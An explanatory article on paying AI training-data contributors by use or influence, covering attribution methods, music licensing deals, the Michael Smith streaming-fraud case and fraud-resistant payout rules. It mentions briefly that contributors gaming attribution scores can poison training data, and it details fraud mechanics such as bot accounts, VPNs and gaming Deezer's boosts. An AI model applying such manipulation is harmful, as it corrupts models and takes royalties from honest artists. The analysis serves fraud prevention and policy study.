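# How pay-per-use schemes for training data invite manipulation and data poisoning

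## How can data contributors be paid by use or by influence?

Generative AI models learn from training data, such as songs, books, articles and pictures, much of which belongs to somebody. Some licensing schemes now promise to pay owners more when a machine fetches or quotes their work more often, or when a calculation finds that the work shaped a model's output. This gives people a reason to inflate the count or manipulate the calculation, much as music services and online advertisers have faced fake plays and fake clicks for years. With training data, altering a work to earn more money may also change the model that learns from it.

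Usage-based schemes pay contributors for each counted event, such as a crawl, a citation or a generated output. Influence-based schemes pay them in proportion to an estimate of how much a piece of their training data affected a model or its outputs.

### Four bases of payment

Under a flat fee, the AI company pays once for a catalogue and owes nothing more, even if its model becomes popular and its revenue grows. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing licences for AI music take this form, with fees set for a whole catalogue or genre. The fee does not depend on which works helped the model most. After signing, a contributor can also do little to raise it by faking use or influence.

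Data contributors can be paid a fee for each counted event instead of a single payment. The event may be a crawl (a program fetching a web page for an AI company), a citation in an AI-written answer, or a generated output. The choice of event matters for cheating because different people cause each one. The AI company sends the crawler, while anyone can trigger a citation by typing a question.

Paying data contributors a share of a pool follows the model of music streaming. According to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), a streaming service divides a portion of its total subscription revenue by all the plays of all its music. This is called a pro-rata pool, because rights holders split one pot of money according to their share of all counted uses. User-centric payment instead divides each subscriber's fee only among the works that subscriber used. Suppose two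 subscribers pay $10 each and the service keeps nothing. One plays song X 10 times and the other plays song Y 90 times. A pro-rata pool gives X a tenth of the $20, or $2, and Y the other $18, while user-centric payment gives each song $10. Because the pro-rata pot is fixed, every fake play takes money from other musicians, whereas under a per-event fee, the company paying the fee loses money on each fake event.

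Payment by influence can't be based on a count of uses. A generated song, for example, draws on patterns from thousands of recordings at once, and nobody can count any of them as "played", so someone has to estimate how much each one contributed.

Contracts can combine these bases for payment. Zhang and colleagues define a creator's pay as a fixed fee plus a royalty equal to a rate multiplied by the creator's influence score and the platform's revenue. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) sketches another combination for creative writing. Writers would share a one-time licence fee, earn a micro-payment whenever the model's suggestion closely resembled a rare creative element in their work, and earn a somewhat larger one if the user then copied the text.

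### One payment, from training set to payout

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a full design for influence payments in AI music. The idea comes from Content ID, the YouTube system that recognises copyrighted music in uploaded videos and passes the video's revenue to the copyright owner. The paper's December 2025 revision has enough detail to follow one payment from start to finish.

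Suppose a company trains a model on licensed songs, and a user prompts it to make a new song that earns money, perhaps from streams or from a video game that licenses it. The company calculates the new song's revenue and must divide the owners' share among the training songs. To do this, it needs an attribution score for each training song. An attribution score is a method's numerical estimate of how much a training example affected the model's behaviour, which here means the making of the new song.

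Deng and colleagues define the ideal score by an experiment. Train the model on the full set of songs and record how likely it is to produce the new song. Take out one training song, retrain from the beginning, and record the likelihood again. Then:

score = log-likelihood with the training song − log-likelihood without it

A large positive score means that the model became less likely to generate the new song when retrained without the training song. Exact scores are impractical at scale because each piece in the training set requires a separate retraining, and one of the team's training sets held 28,000 pieces.

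The practical substitute uses gradients. A gradient is the direction and size of the change that a training example calls for in a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Suppose a model has only two parameters. Training song A calls for raising the first by 3 and the second by 1, written (3, 1), and training song B calls for (0, 4). Making the new song more likely would require a change of (2, 0). Each training song's score is found by multiplying its entries by the matching entries for the new song and adding the results. A scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 because training on it moved the model towards the new song, while B scores 0 because it changed only the second parameter, which the new song doesn't require changing. The score also depends on the size of the change, so A would have scored 12 if it had called for (6, 2).

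The influence function, a standard method of this kind, adds a correction for how sharply the model's error curves as its parameters change. The estimate is −g_f H⁻¹ g, where g_f is the gradient of the new song's likelihood, g is the gradient of the model's error on the training song, and H is the Hessian, the table of those curvatures. The minus sign is needed because one gradient points towards higher likelihood and the other towards higher error. Computing this directly is impractical for real models because they have too many parameters. Two variants, TRAK and LoGra, need less computation because they compress the gradients before comparing them, and both come up often in work on paying for data.

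Deng and colleagues tested how close the estimates come to the ideal by removing random groups of training songs, retraining the model each time, and comparing the estimates' ranking of the groups with the ranking from retraining. Perfect agreement would score 1, and random estimates scored near 0. TRAK scored 0.30 and 0.37 on two music datasets, and LoGra scored 0.35 and 0.41. Even 0.41 is weak agreement on which to base payments. Software that measures how alike two pieces sound scored at most 0.07 on the one dataset where the team tried it, so a scheme that paid for resemblance would pay different people from one that paid for influence.

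A top-k rule pays only for the k training examples with the highest attribution scores for an output. Deng and colleagues simulated three versions, which split the money equally, in proportion to the scores, or with weights of 1/r, where r is the example's rank. In an invented example, the new song earns $1.65 for the owners, k is 3, and four training songs have scores of 8, 4, 3 and 2.

| Training song | Score | Equal shares | In proportion to score | Weighted by rank |
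|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song 1 | 8 | $0.55 | $0.88 | $0.90 |
| Song 2 | 4 | $0.55 | $0.44 | $0.45 |
| Song 3 | 3 | $0.55 | $0.33 | $0.30 |
| Song 4 | 2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Song 4 contributed something but earns nothing. If its score rose slightly above 3, it would replace song 3 and, under equal shares, collect the full 55 cents. With a cut-off like this one, a small change in a score can greatly increase the payment if it moves a song past the cut-off.

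The value of k also determines how many people are paid. In the simulation of 500 generated pieces and all 28,000 training pieces, the top 1% of training pieces received 59.6% of royalties at k = 1. At k = 500, the top 1% received 2.6% with equal shares and 10.8% with rank weights.

*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) applies the equal-shares rule to text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. An author's share at each token is the number of that author's examples in the top k, divided by k, and these shares are averaged over the tokens. If an author has 300 of the top 1,000 examples at one token and 100 at the next, the author earns 20% of the money for the pair. Books out of copyright also compete for places in the top k, and the AI company keeps the money for each place they take.

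The Shapley value, from game theory, offers another way to divide the money. It is a contributor's average marginal contribution over all orders in which contributors could join. Say a model trained on Ann's songs alone is worth $6, on Ben's alone $4, and on both together $8. If Ann joins first, she adds $6 and Ben adds $2. If Ben joins first, he adds $4 and Ann adds $4. The averages are $5 for Ann and $3 for Ben, which add up to the full $8. Removing one contributor at a time, as in the retraining experiment, would credit Ann with $4 and Ben with $2 and leave $2 unassigned, because their songs are partly redundant. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computing, because they require knowing what a model trained on each possible group of contributors would be worth, and twenty contributors can form more than a million groups.

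*What's a Credit Worth?*, which shares four authors with the royalty proposal, is much more doubtful that the scores are good enough to base payments on. Zhang and colleagues measure how well a creator's score tracks the creator's true contribution. They find the true contribution by leaving whole catalogues out of training. In their model, a score that is pure noise is rated 0 and a perfect score is rated 1, and the suitable royalty rate is this rating divided by the creator's aversion to risk. The noisier the score, the larger the share of pay that should come as a flat fee.

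In a test of 22 catalogues with an audio model, flat fees came out best for nearly all the creators. For six of the 22, one scoring method gave higher scores to smaller true contributions. Two methods could also rank creators in much the same order but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. An equal-shares rule would still work in that case because it uses only the ranking, but a royalty proportional to the score would not. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which develops a scoring method, warns that scores alone do not establish "entitlement to compensation".

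### The schemes of late 2026

Several organisations have signed licences or announced partnerships, but none has announced how much any contributor has been paid by use or by influence.

STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, has the most developed influence scheme. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that STIM launched its AI licence in September 2025 on behalf of 100,000 artists. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs. AI companies pay a mix of licensing fees and revenue shares, according to CDO Magazine. STIM divides the money for training equally among all works in the licence, which gives members a reason to register more works. It divides the money for outputs according to attribution or, where attribution proves unreliable, according to how the AI service used the works in its training data.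 STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to use an approved attribution provider and report which works influenced the generated music, and to what extent.

CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* presented these revenues as "auditable in real time". STIM, however, calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and is asking for monthly analyses at first, partly to learn how well the technology works. The licence already has a licensee, but the part that pays by influence is still being tested.

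Sureel, the attribution company that Songfox uses, also has an agreement with Symphonic, which distributes independent artists' recordings to music services. In July 2026 the two companies promised payments "tied to measurable contribution", but did not say how they would measure contribution or when they would pay anyone. On 18 November Symphonic announced a further deal with Sonilo, a start-up that generates soundtracks from video and text prompts. Sonilo says it provides attribution reports to help pay rights holders. The companies have not disclosed the financial terms or how many artists have joined, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026). Symphonic's general AI programme pays artists 80% of the net revenue it collects, with no guaranteed minimum. Artists have to enter their whole account rather than selected recordings.

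The Canadian society SOCAN named the company Musical AI as an approved attribution partner in July 2026. Musical AI's software would score the recording and the underlying composition separately, but the partnership does not yet set up a royalty system, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026).

Counting use is simpler on the web. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of websites, opened Pay Per Crawl as a private trial in July 2025. An AI company's crawler receives a page if it signals that it will pay. Otherwise, it gets a "402 Payment Required" reply with a price. Cloudflare handles the billing. The service was still in private trial that December, when Cloudflare added a way for crawlers to look up which sites charge, according to its *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025).

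By July 2026 Cloudflare had decided that crawls were the wrong thing to count. A page might be "crawled once and then cited in thousands of answers", in the words of its *Making AI search smarter*, or crawled repeatedly and never used. PPC Land reported that more than half the crawling by bots that Cloudflare classes as legitimate re-fetches pages that have not changed. Cloudflare is therefore changing its pay-per-crawl product into Pay Per Use and has begun two experiments. Ceramic.ai would pay publishers when their content appears in its search results, and You.com would let AI agents buy a specific piece of premium content when they need it. Neither company has disclosed prices.

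Other publishers deal with AI companies directly. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Cloudflare counted more than 50 major content licences between publishers and AI platforms in a year, but the count doesn't show how many of them pay by use.

### Who could cheat, and what each party controls

Contributors control what their works contain, how many they submit, and how many names they use. Copies cost almost nothing to make, which *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) lists among the differences between data and land, labour or capital. This makes it easy to supply material to sybils, which are false identities run by someone who already takes part under another name. Contributors can also rewrite a work to raise its score, and this cheating can become data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves worse or differently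 in a way the attacker wants.

Users control the prompts, plays and clicks that determine payment under a pay-per-use scheme. An honest user has no stake in who gets paid, but a contributor who also opens user accounts can use them to increase their own pay. US prosecutors accused Michael Smith of doing this in 2024, when they charged him with having bots play AI-made songs on streaming services.

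Distributors and collecting societies decide who can take part, pass on ownership records, and handle payments to artists. They may have incentives both to prevent fraud and to tolerate it. A distributor with a bad reputation could lose its licences, but Symphonic takes 20% of whatever its artists collect, including anything they collect dishonestly.

The AI company has the most control and the opposite motive, since it gains when the use count or influence score comes out low. It picks the training data, sets the model's final parameters and keeps the records of outputs and revenue. To limit this control, Keating and colleagues give the scoring to an independent attributor that holds authentic copies of the works and examines the same model that served the users. Even so, the company's ordinary choices about further training cut authors' share of the money by as much as 62.5%.

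In practice, the attributor may have a stake in the scores. Warner Music Group agreed in June 2026 to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. The deal would put a company that owns many songs in charge of scoring them.

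## How did fake plays on music services earn royalties?

Music services already pay by use, and Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, committed the best-documented fraud against them. From about 2017 to 2024, he used thousands of accounts to play his own songs around the clock and collected the royalties. Most of the detail comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), which describes the scheme and quotes Smith's emails. No jury weighed these details, because Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy in March 2026. That October, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

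### Why Smith needed so many songs

If an unknown song suddenly gets millions of plays, a streaming service is likely to look into it. Smith had learned this by May 2019, when he wrote to a partner, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." He had to spread the plays across many songs, and his own catalogue was far too small for that.

He first used a music publicist's catalogue. Then he tried selling fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither approach brought in enough songs. In 2018 he began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, and by October they had tested the idea with hundreds of thousands of plays of AI-generated music.

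Under a contract signed in February 2019, the company would supply Smith with 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, which he would own outright. He would pay $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, each song cost him between 20 cents and $2. The company's chief executive called the product "instant music".

The files arrived with long strings of letters and numbers for names. Smith gave them randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and made-up artist names, such as "Calm Knuckles". He eventually received hundreds of thousands of songs, and they became harder to tell from human work. In August 2020 the chief executive told him that the quality was now 10 to 20 times better and that the software could generate vocals.

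Smith estimated in 2017 that he could produce about 661,000 plays a day. That is about 13 daily plays per song if spread over 50,000 songs, and about three if spread over 200,000. A song with three plays a day looks like any other obscure song. Prosecutors wrote that if Smith spread a billion plays over tens of thousands of songs, each song would be streamed only "a couple of times". This is roughly right for a single day, but over the whole scheme, a billion plays across 50,000 songs comes to 20,000 plays each.

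### How he ran and paid for the accounts

Smith bought email addresses in bulk, often under invented names, and used them to open accounts on services such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He paid people in the United States and abroad to sign up for them. He usually bought family plans, which cost less per listener than individual subscriptions. In a May 2017 email, he told one helper to make up names and addresses, to keep them the same within each family, and to make everyone over 18.

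Paying for thousands of subscriptions with one bank card would have exposed Smith. He therefore told a financial company in Manhattan that dozens of his invented listeners were his employees, and the company provided debit cards for them. Between about 2020 and 2023, he loaded $1.3 million of his royalties onto these cards and paid for the accounts that produced more fake plays.

The accounts ran on virtual computers that Smith rented from cloud companies. On each computer, several accounts played music at the same time in separate browser tabs, and small programs called macros kept the songs going. He connected through virtual private networks, which hide where a connection comes from. Without them, the services could have seen that all the accounts were connecting from his house.

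### What the plays earned

On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself a calculation of what the accounts could earn. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 streaming accounts, and he reckoned that each streaming account could play about 636 songs a day at an average royalty of half a cent:

52 × 20 = 1,040 streaming accounts

1,040 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day

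$3,307.20 × 365 = $1,207,128 a year

An account that plays 636 songs a day has to start a new one every 136 seconds, around the clock. At Smith's rate, it earns $3.18 a day, or about $95 a month, which would cover a $10 monthly subscription in just over three days. The trade news site CMU points out that fraudsters can earn more in royalties than they spend on subscriptions, at least until someone catches them.

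Smith's calculation was an estimate that he emailed a year before he started using AI songs, but news coverage has sometimes treated it as a record of what happened. Fortune (2024), for example, reported that the accounts generated about 661,000 plays a day and $1.2 million a year. Smith's income did reach about that level. In June 2019 he told his partners that the plays were earning about $110,000 a month, a rate of about $1.3 million a year.

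In one month of 2023, the accounts produced 80.9 million plays of artificial tracks, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about 2.7 million a day, four times the 2017 estimate. But each play seems to have earned less than Smith had assumed. In February 2024 he boasted of over 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play.

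### The warnings, the plea and the sentence

Smith received his first known warning on 6 March 2018, when a distributor told him that one of his songs showed signs usually linked to streaming abuse. He asked the distributor to release it anyway and wrote that he had "no intentions of committing streaming fraud". In October, the same month he began faking plays of AI songs, the distributor told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his music. Smith replied, "There is absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever!"

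By March 2019 Smith was working with another distributor. A streaming service told that company it believed he had faked plays. He demanded proof from the service, complained that it had withheld money it owed him, and said he had used "promotion companies who claim to be legitimate". In March 2023 he promised yet another distributor he would not engage in fraudulent streaming. If a distributor refused to carry his music, he could take it to a competitor.

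The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), the US nonprofit that collects songwriters' royalties for the digital reproduction of their songs, halted Smith's payments in March and April 2023 and confronted him about the fraud. It had also asked how he could produce so much music so quickly, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Smith's representatives insisted that he had written everything himself and that his promoters also worked for the major record labels.

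The MLC could hold back only the royalties it handled itself. Other organisations pay songwriters for the public performance of their songs, and the services pay for recordings through distributors and record companies. Prosecutors say the fraud went on into 2024.

That September, prosecutors charged Smith with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy. Each charge carried up to 20 years in prison. Smith at first pleaded not guilty, but on 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one conspiracy count, which carried a maximum of five years. Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

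Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that Smith's lawyers had asked the judge not to send him to prison, arguing in part that the publicity would already deter others. But the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people were more likely to try this kind of fraud because they saw little legal risk in it. They had some reason to think this, since no one before Smith had been convicted of streaming fraud in the United States.

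Accounts of the case give two totals for the money. In the 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that Smith had obtained "more than $10 million", but they never had to prove that figure at trial. In his plea deal, he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, as The Music Network reported. Some journalists still used the larger total after he was sentenced, including Leong (2026) in *AI Music Fraudster Forced To Face The Music With 18-Month Sentence*.

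Smith's own figure of $12 million is higher than both, but it comes from a boast and may include royalties he had earned on paper but never received. He also didn't keep all the money that came in. The $1.3 million for debit cards came out of it, and in June 2019 he told his two partners that each of them was receiving 10% of the proceeds.

### Who lost the money

Because streaming services generally pay from a pro-rata pool, nearly all the money that fake plays earn comes out of other people's royalties.

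Suppose that 99 honest subscribers each pay $10 and play 500 songs a month. For simplicity, assume the service passes on all its revenue, so musicians share $990. A fraudster then opens one more account for $10 and has it play 636 songs a day for 30 days, which makes 19,080 plays. The pool rises to $1,000, but the fraudster's songs have 28% of all the plays and collect $278. The other musicians receive $722, so they lose $268, which is the fraudster's profit after paying for the subscription. Under user-centric payment, the account could have earned no more than its own $10.

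In Smith's case, songwriters lost money from the pool for compositions, and performers and record companies lost money from the pool for recordings. Smith owned his songs outright, so he could draw on both pools.

His lawyers argued at sentencing that the fraud had not really affected any artists or songwriters, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. The argument has some force only when applied to a single musician. If streaming brings in $20 billion a year, a fraud of $1.2 million takes 0.006% of it, and someone who should have earned $10,000 loses about 60 cents. Across all musicians, though, these small losses add up to the full amount taken from the pool.

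Nobody would notice 60 cents missing from a royalty statement. The streaming service can spot the fraud much more easily, because it can see the accounts and what they play, but it has less money at stake. It pays out the same percentage of its revenue whether the plays are real or fake, and it keeps part of the fees for the fake subscriptions.

### Other forms of the fraud

Smith's method also works without AI. In March 2024, a Danish court convicted a man of using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man*, prosecutors said the tracks were other artists' work with the tempo and length changed, and the court found him guilty of breaching copyright on 37 of them. Altering existing recordings gave him a cheap supply of tracks, as AI later did for Smith.

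The Danish operation was much smaller. The man reportedly had 69 accounts, and CMU (2024) roughly estimated that each would have needed 700 to 750 plays a day, not far above Smith's 636. With so few tracks, he also became conspicuous, ranking as the 46th highest-earning composer from streaming in Denmark between 2014 and 2017. Prosecutors originally claimed that he had made 4.38 million kroner (about $635,000) but could prove only 2 million. The court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and an appeal court raised this to 24 months in February 2025 after finding evidence of more extensive fraud.

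Other musicians pay someone else to produce the fake plays. Sellers may call this promotion, and Smith tried to sell plays before he turned to AI. Buyers may want royalties or may just want to look popular, since a high play count can impress listeners and record labels. Fake plays take money from the pool even when the buyer only wants to look popular. According to CMU, the music industry has sued companies in several countries for selling fake plays.

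Paid promotion makes it harder to tell who is to blame for fake plays, because a musician can hire a promoter in good faith and receive them without knowing it. This made Smith's story about promotion companies a useful excuse. One of his distributors tried to close this gap by banning customers from employing others to fake plays. Its terms also counted any play that didn't come from "bona fide end-user listening" as fake, whether a person or a machine produced it, so paying people to press play would also break the rules.

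A fraudster can also hijack real subscribers' accounts and play songs through them. The subscribers pay the monthly fees, and the fake plays are mixed in with their own listening, which makes the fake plays harder to detect than those from a new account that plays music nonstop.

Uploading a track under another artist's name can earn royalties without any fake plays. AI-generated songs have been appearing on real artists' Spotify profiles for years, according to the website AI Musicpreneur. Fans may play such a song because they trust the name, and the royalties go to whoever uploaded it. A check for bots would not catch this, because the listeners are real.

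### How common are fake plays?

Hypebot reported that Apple Music has flagged 2 billion fraudulent plays. The count comes from Apple's own records, but it covers only the plays that Apple caught. Calculating their share of all listening would require the total number of plays over the same period. At the 0.3 cents a play that Smith's boast implies, the flagged plays would be worth about $6 million.

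Beatdapp, a company that sells fraud detection, puts the cost of streaming fraud far higher, at $2 billion a year, or roughly 10% of global streaming revenue, according to AI Musicpreneur. At 0.3 cents per play, that would take about 670 billion fake plays a year, more than 300 times the number Apple flagged. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Apple Music is only one service and some fraud goes undetected. But Beatdapp has a commercial interest in a high estimate, and without a published method, readers can't tell how much of the $2 billion is based on observed fraud.

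Court cases can't settle the matter either, because they cover only the people who were caught. CMU argues that Smith's kind of fraud should in theory be the easiest to spot, since it involves little-known artists getting many plays, often from relatively few accounts. Even so, he continued the fraud for about six years after his first warning.

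## Did new payout rules make fake plays less profitable?

Michael Smith made money because each of his accounts could earn far more in royalties than its subscription cost. Since 2021, several music services have changed how they pay, partly to close that gap. SoundCloud and Deezer now limit how much money a single account can direct. Spotify has stopped paying for its least-played tracks and, like Apple Music, charges distributors for fake plays. In theory, the limits on each account cut a fraudster's profit the most, but the evidence that any of these rules reduced fraud in practice is much weaker.

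### What one fake account earns under each rule

A hypothetical service has 1,000 real subscribers. Each month, every subscriber pays €10, of which €7 goes to rights holders, and plays 300 tracks. A fraudster opens one more account for €10 and has a bot play the fraudster's own tracks 20,000 times a month. The bot starts a track every 130 seconds, close to the pace Smith planned.

Under a pro-rata pool, the extra account adds €7 to the pot and 20,000 plays to the other 300,000:

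1,001 × €7 = €7,007 in the pool

20,000 ÷ 320,000 = 6.25% of all plays

6.25% × €7,007 = €438 for the fraudster

If the service counts at most 1,000 plays a month from each account, the bot's share falls to 1,000 out of 301,000 plays, worth €23. Under user-centric payment, the account can return only the €7 it put in.

| Payout rule | Fraudster receives | Profit after the €10 fee | Left for other artists |
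|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata pool | €438 | €428 | €6,569 |
| Pro-rata pool, 1,000-play cap | €23 | €13 | €6,984 |
| User-centric payment | €7 | −€3 | €7,000 |

The 1,000-play cap removes 97% of the profit. Some remains because the cap is more than three times what an ordinary subscriber plays. An average account directs about €7 of the pool. An account needs 10/7 of the average number of plays, here 429, to direct €10 and recover its fee. The bot would lose money under any cap below 429, and a cap of 300 would leave it with €7, the same as under user-centric payment.

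A fraudster could respond to the 1,000-play cap by opening more accounts. About 37 accounts playing 1,000 tracks each would make the same profit as the single uncapped bot. The subscriptions would cost €370 instead of €10, so the fraudster would have more to lose. But each account would play only 33 tracks a day, which looks like ordinary listening.

### User-centric payment at SoundCloud

SoundCloud began paying this way on 1 April 2021, under the name "fan-powered royalties" (Boero, 2021, *SoundCloud Introduces Fan-Powered Royalties*). It applies the rule to both advertising and subscription revenue. According to SoundCloud's *Fan-powered Royalties*, an artist's share depends on how much of a fan's monthly listening time went to that artist, so a bot gains nothing by playing very short tracks in quick succession.

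The only published result is about what honest artists earn. SoundCloud cites a report by MIDiA Research, a music-industry research firm, which found that over 56% of artists in the scheme earn more than they did under pro-rata payment. This shows that the rule moved money between artists, but it doesn't measure fraud before or after the change. According to RouteNote's *SoundCloud’s fan-powered royalties explained*, not all SoundCloud artists were eligible when the scheme began.

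In the worked example, user-centric payment makes the bot unprofitable only because the fraudster has paid €10 to get €7 back. A free account costs the fraudster nothing. SoundCloud's calculation includes the number of ads a fan has viewed, so any advertising money the fraudster receives from a bot on a free account is profit, and the advertiser bears the loss.

Hijacked accounts cause the same problem on paid plans. Suppose a fraudster breaks into one of the 1,000 real subscribers' accounts and adds 20,000 plays to the subscriber's own 300. User-centric payment gives the fraudster €6.90 of the €7 and leaves 10 cents for the artists the subscriber chose. This is much less than the €438 from a pro-rata pool, but nearly all of it is profit because the fraudster hasn't paid for the subscription.

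User-centric payment can make hijacking more attractive when the victim rarely listens to music. If a subscriber plays 10 tracks in a month and a fraudster adds 10 more, the fraudster collects half of the €7, or €3.50. Those 10 plays would earn about 23 cents in the pro-rata pool. An account with 20 plays in a month is also unlikely to raise suspicion.

### Deezer's cap and boosts

The French streaming service Deezer kept its pool but capped each account's influence on it. It designed its "artist-centric" model with Universal Music Group, one of the three major record companies, and launched it in France at the end of 2023. In their September announcement, Universal Music Group and Deezer (2023) promised higher payments for some artists and stricter fraud detection. The cap appeared a month later in a press release about songwriters' royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer’s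 ‘artist-centric’ model now has a new ‘user-centric’ element*.

Deezer counts at most 1,000 plays a month from each user, and the average user makes 600. If an account exceeds the limit, Deezer reduces the weight of all its plays, so each counts as half a play if the account makes 2,000, or a fifth if it makes 5,000. CMU (Complete Music Update, 2025) called this a "watered down version" of the user-centric payment that Deezer had once championed.

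Deezer's cap may leave a small profit on a full-price subscription. An account at the cap counts for 1.67 times as much as one with 600 plays. If 70% of fees go to rights holders, as in the worked example, a €10 account would return about €11.70. At the royalty rate Smith expected, though, the cap would have cut an account's earnings from about $95 a month to $5, less than the price of a subscription.

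Smith paid less per account by using family plans, and Deezer's family plan covers up to six accounts. But Deezer (2026) told investors that it calculates record companies' shares separately for each country and type of subscription. A fraudster with family-plan accounts can therefore draw only on the fees from other family plans. Deezer also offers free trials of one to three months. If plays during a trial earn royalties, even a capped account makes a profit.

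According to the same filing, Deezer aims to lower its limit on heavy users "to 1 over time", so that heavy use has no extra effect. If this means that no user will count for more than an average one, a €10 account would return about €7, so fake subscriptions would lose money.

The boosts in Deezer's model are easier to game. Plays count double for an artist who has at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 listeners. They also count double when a listener searches for the song instead of hearing it through an algorithm, and a play that gets both boosts counts four times. A bot can get the search boost by typing a song title into the search box. To get the artist boost, a fraudster with 500 accounts, fewer than Smith had, could invent 500 artists and have every account play each of them twice a month. Each account would make exactly 1,000 plays, within the cap, and each artist would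 have 1,000 plays from 500 listeners.

Many real musicians can't meet that standard. Fewer than 10% of the acts on Spotify in 2022 had more than 500 monthly listeners, according to Music Business Worldwide. A boost meant to favour "professional artists" would exclude most of these acts but still go to a fraudster with enough accounts.

### Which rules are fraud-proof?

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, used the Smith case to define what a payout rule would need to do to make such fraud unprofitable. They assume that every account costs the same and that the service can't tell fake accounts or artists from real ones. They call a rule fraud-proof if, for any group of artists and any number of fake accounts:

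the group's pay with the fake accounts − its pay without them ≤ the fake accounts' subscription fees

The definition covers groups of artists because a fraudster can spread plays over many invented ones. A pro-rata pool does not meet the definition, since one €10 account in the worked example raises the fraudster's pay by €438. User-centric payment meets it because a new account adds its own money and does not change how other accounts' money is divided.

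A fraudster can also pay real subscribers' fees in return for control over what they play, as streaming farms do. Ghosh and colleagues call a payout rule bribery-proof if changing the plays of some existing accounts never raises any group's pay by more than one fee per account. The same limit applies to a hijacker's income, but hijacking can still be profitable under a bribery-proof rule because the hijacker hasn't paid the fees.

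The third definition concerns false identities. A rule is Sybil-proof if artists can't raise their total pay by splitting into several names or merging when each listener's total plays for them stay the same. Suppose a service divides each subscriber's €7 equally among the artists that subscriber played. If a subscriber plays three artists, each receives €2.33. If one of them splits into two names and the subscriber plays both, that artist receives two of the four shares, or €3.50. The equal split therefore isn't Sybil-proof, although it is fraud-proof and bribery-proof because each subscriber's fee is divided separately.

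Ghosh and colleagues propose a fourth rule, ScaledUserProp. Each account directs a fixed amount of money per play until it has directed its entire subscription fee, and further plays only divide that fee more finely. The service sets the amount per play so that the total comes to the rights holders' usual share of revenue. In the worked example, the bot reaches its €10 limit, and the real subscribers' 300,000 plays must share the remaining €6,997:

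€6,997 ÷ 300,000 = 2.33 cents per play

€10 ÷ 2.33 cents = 429 plays

The rule works like Deezer's cap, except that the cap falls automatically at the point where an account has earned back its fee. If no account exceeds the cap, the rule pays exactly what a pro-rata pool would.

| Payout rule | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof | Bot's owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata pool | No | No | Yes | €438 |
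| User-centric payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | €7 |
| Equal split of each fee | Yes | Yes | No | €7 |
| ScaledUserProp | Yes | Yes | Yes | €10 |

Under ScaledUserProp, the fraudster gets the full €10 back, because the service takes no cut from the bot's account and a larger one from lighter users. This satisfies the definition, which rules out profit but doesn't require a loss. A musician who wanted fake plays only to look popular could get them for free, whereas under user-centric payment they would cost €3 an account. ScaledUserProp does better against the hijacker who adds 10 plays to a quiet account, since those plays earn 23 cents instead of €3.50.

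Ghosh and colleagues prove that any fraud-proof rule sacrifices some fairness. Suppose a service promised that no artist would earn more than five times as much per play as another. A bot with enough plays would then receive nearly the whole pool, far more than the fee it paid. Under user-centric payment in the worked example, a real subscriber's play is worth 2.3 cents and one of the bot's is worth 0.035 cents, a 67-fold difference. That difference makes the fraud unprofitable, but the same rule also pays less per play to an honest band whose fans listen all day.

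The team applied the rules to a dataset of 27 billion plays by about 583,000 listeners to see how large these differences might be in practice. Of the three fraud-proof rules, the equal split gave the least even pay per play and ScaledUserProp gave the most even, especially when the service kept a sizeable cut. If the service keeps nothing, ScaledUserProp becomes ordinary user-centric payment and loses this advantage. The experiment compared how the rules pay artists and did not include fraudsters who adapt to them.

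Ghosh and colleagues also argue that a pro-rata pool makes fraud hard to find. They prove that it is NP-hard to pick out a small group of artists whose earnings depend suspiciously on some set of accounts, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. The result concerns the hardest cases and uses only play counts, while real services can also look at where an account connects from and how it behaves.

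### Spotify's minimum of 1,000 plays

Spotify's new rule applies to tracks instead of accounts. Since April 2024 a track has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify doesn't disclose because fraudsters could use the figure. VUT, the association of German independent music companies, puts this minimum at 50 in *Änderungen der Spotify-Richtlinien zum 1. Januar 2024* (2024).

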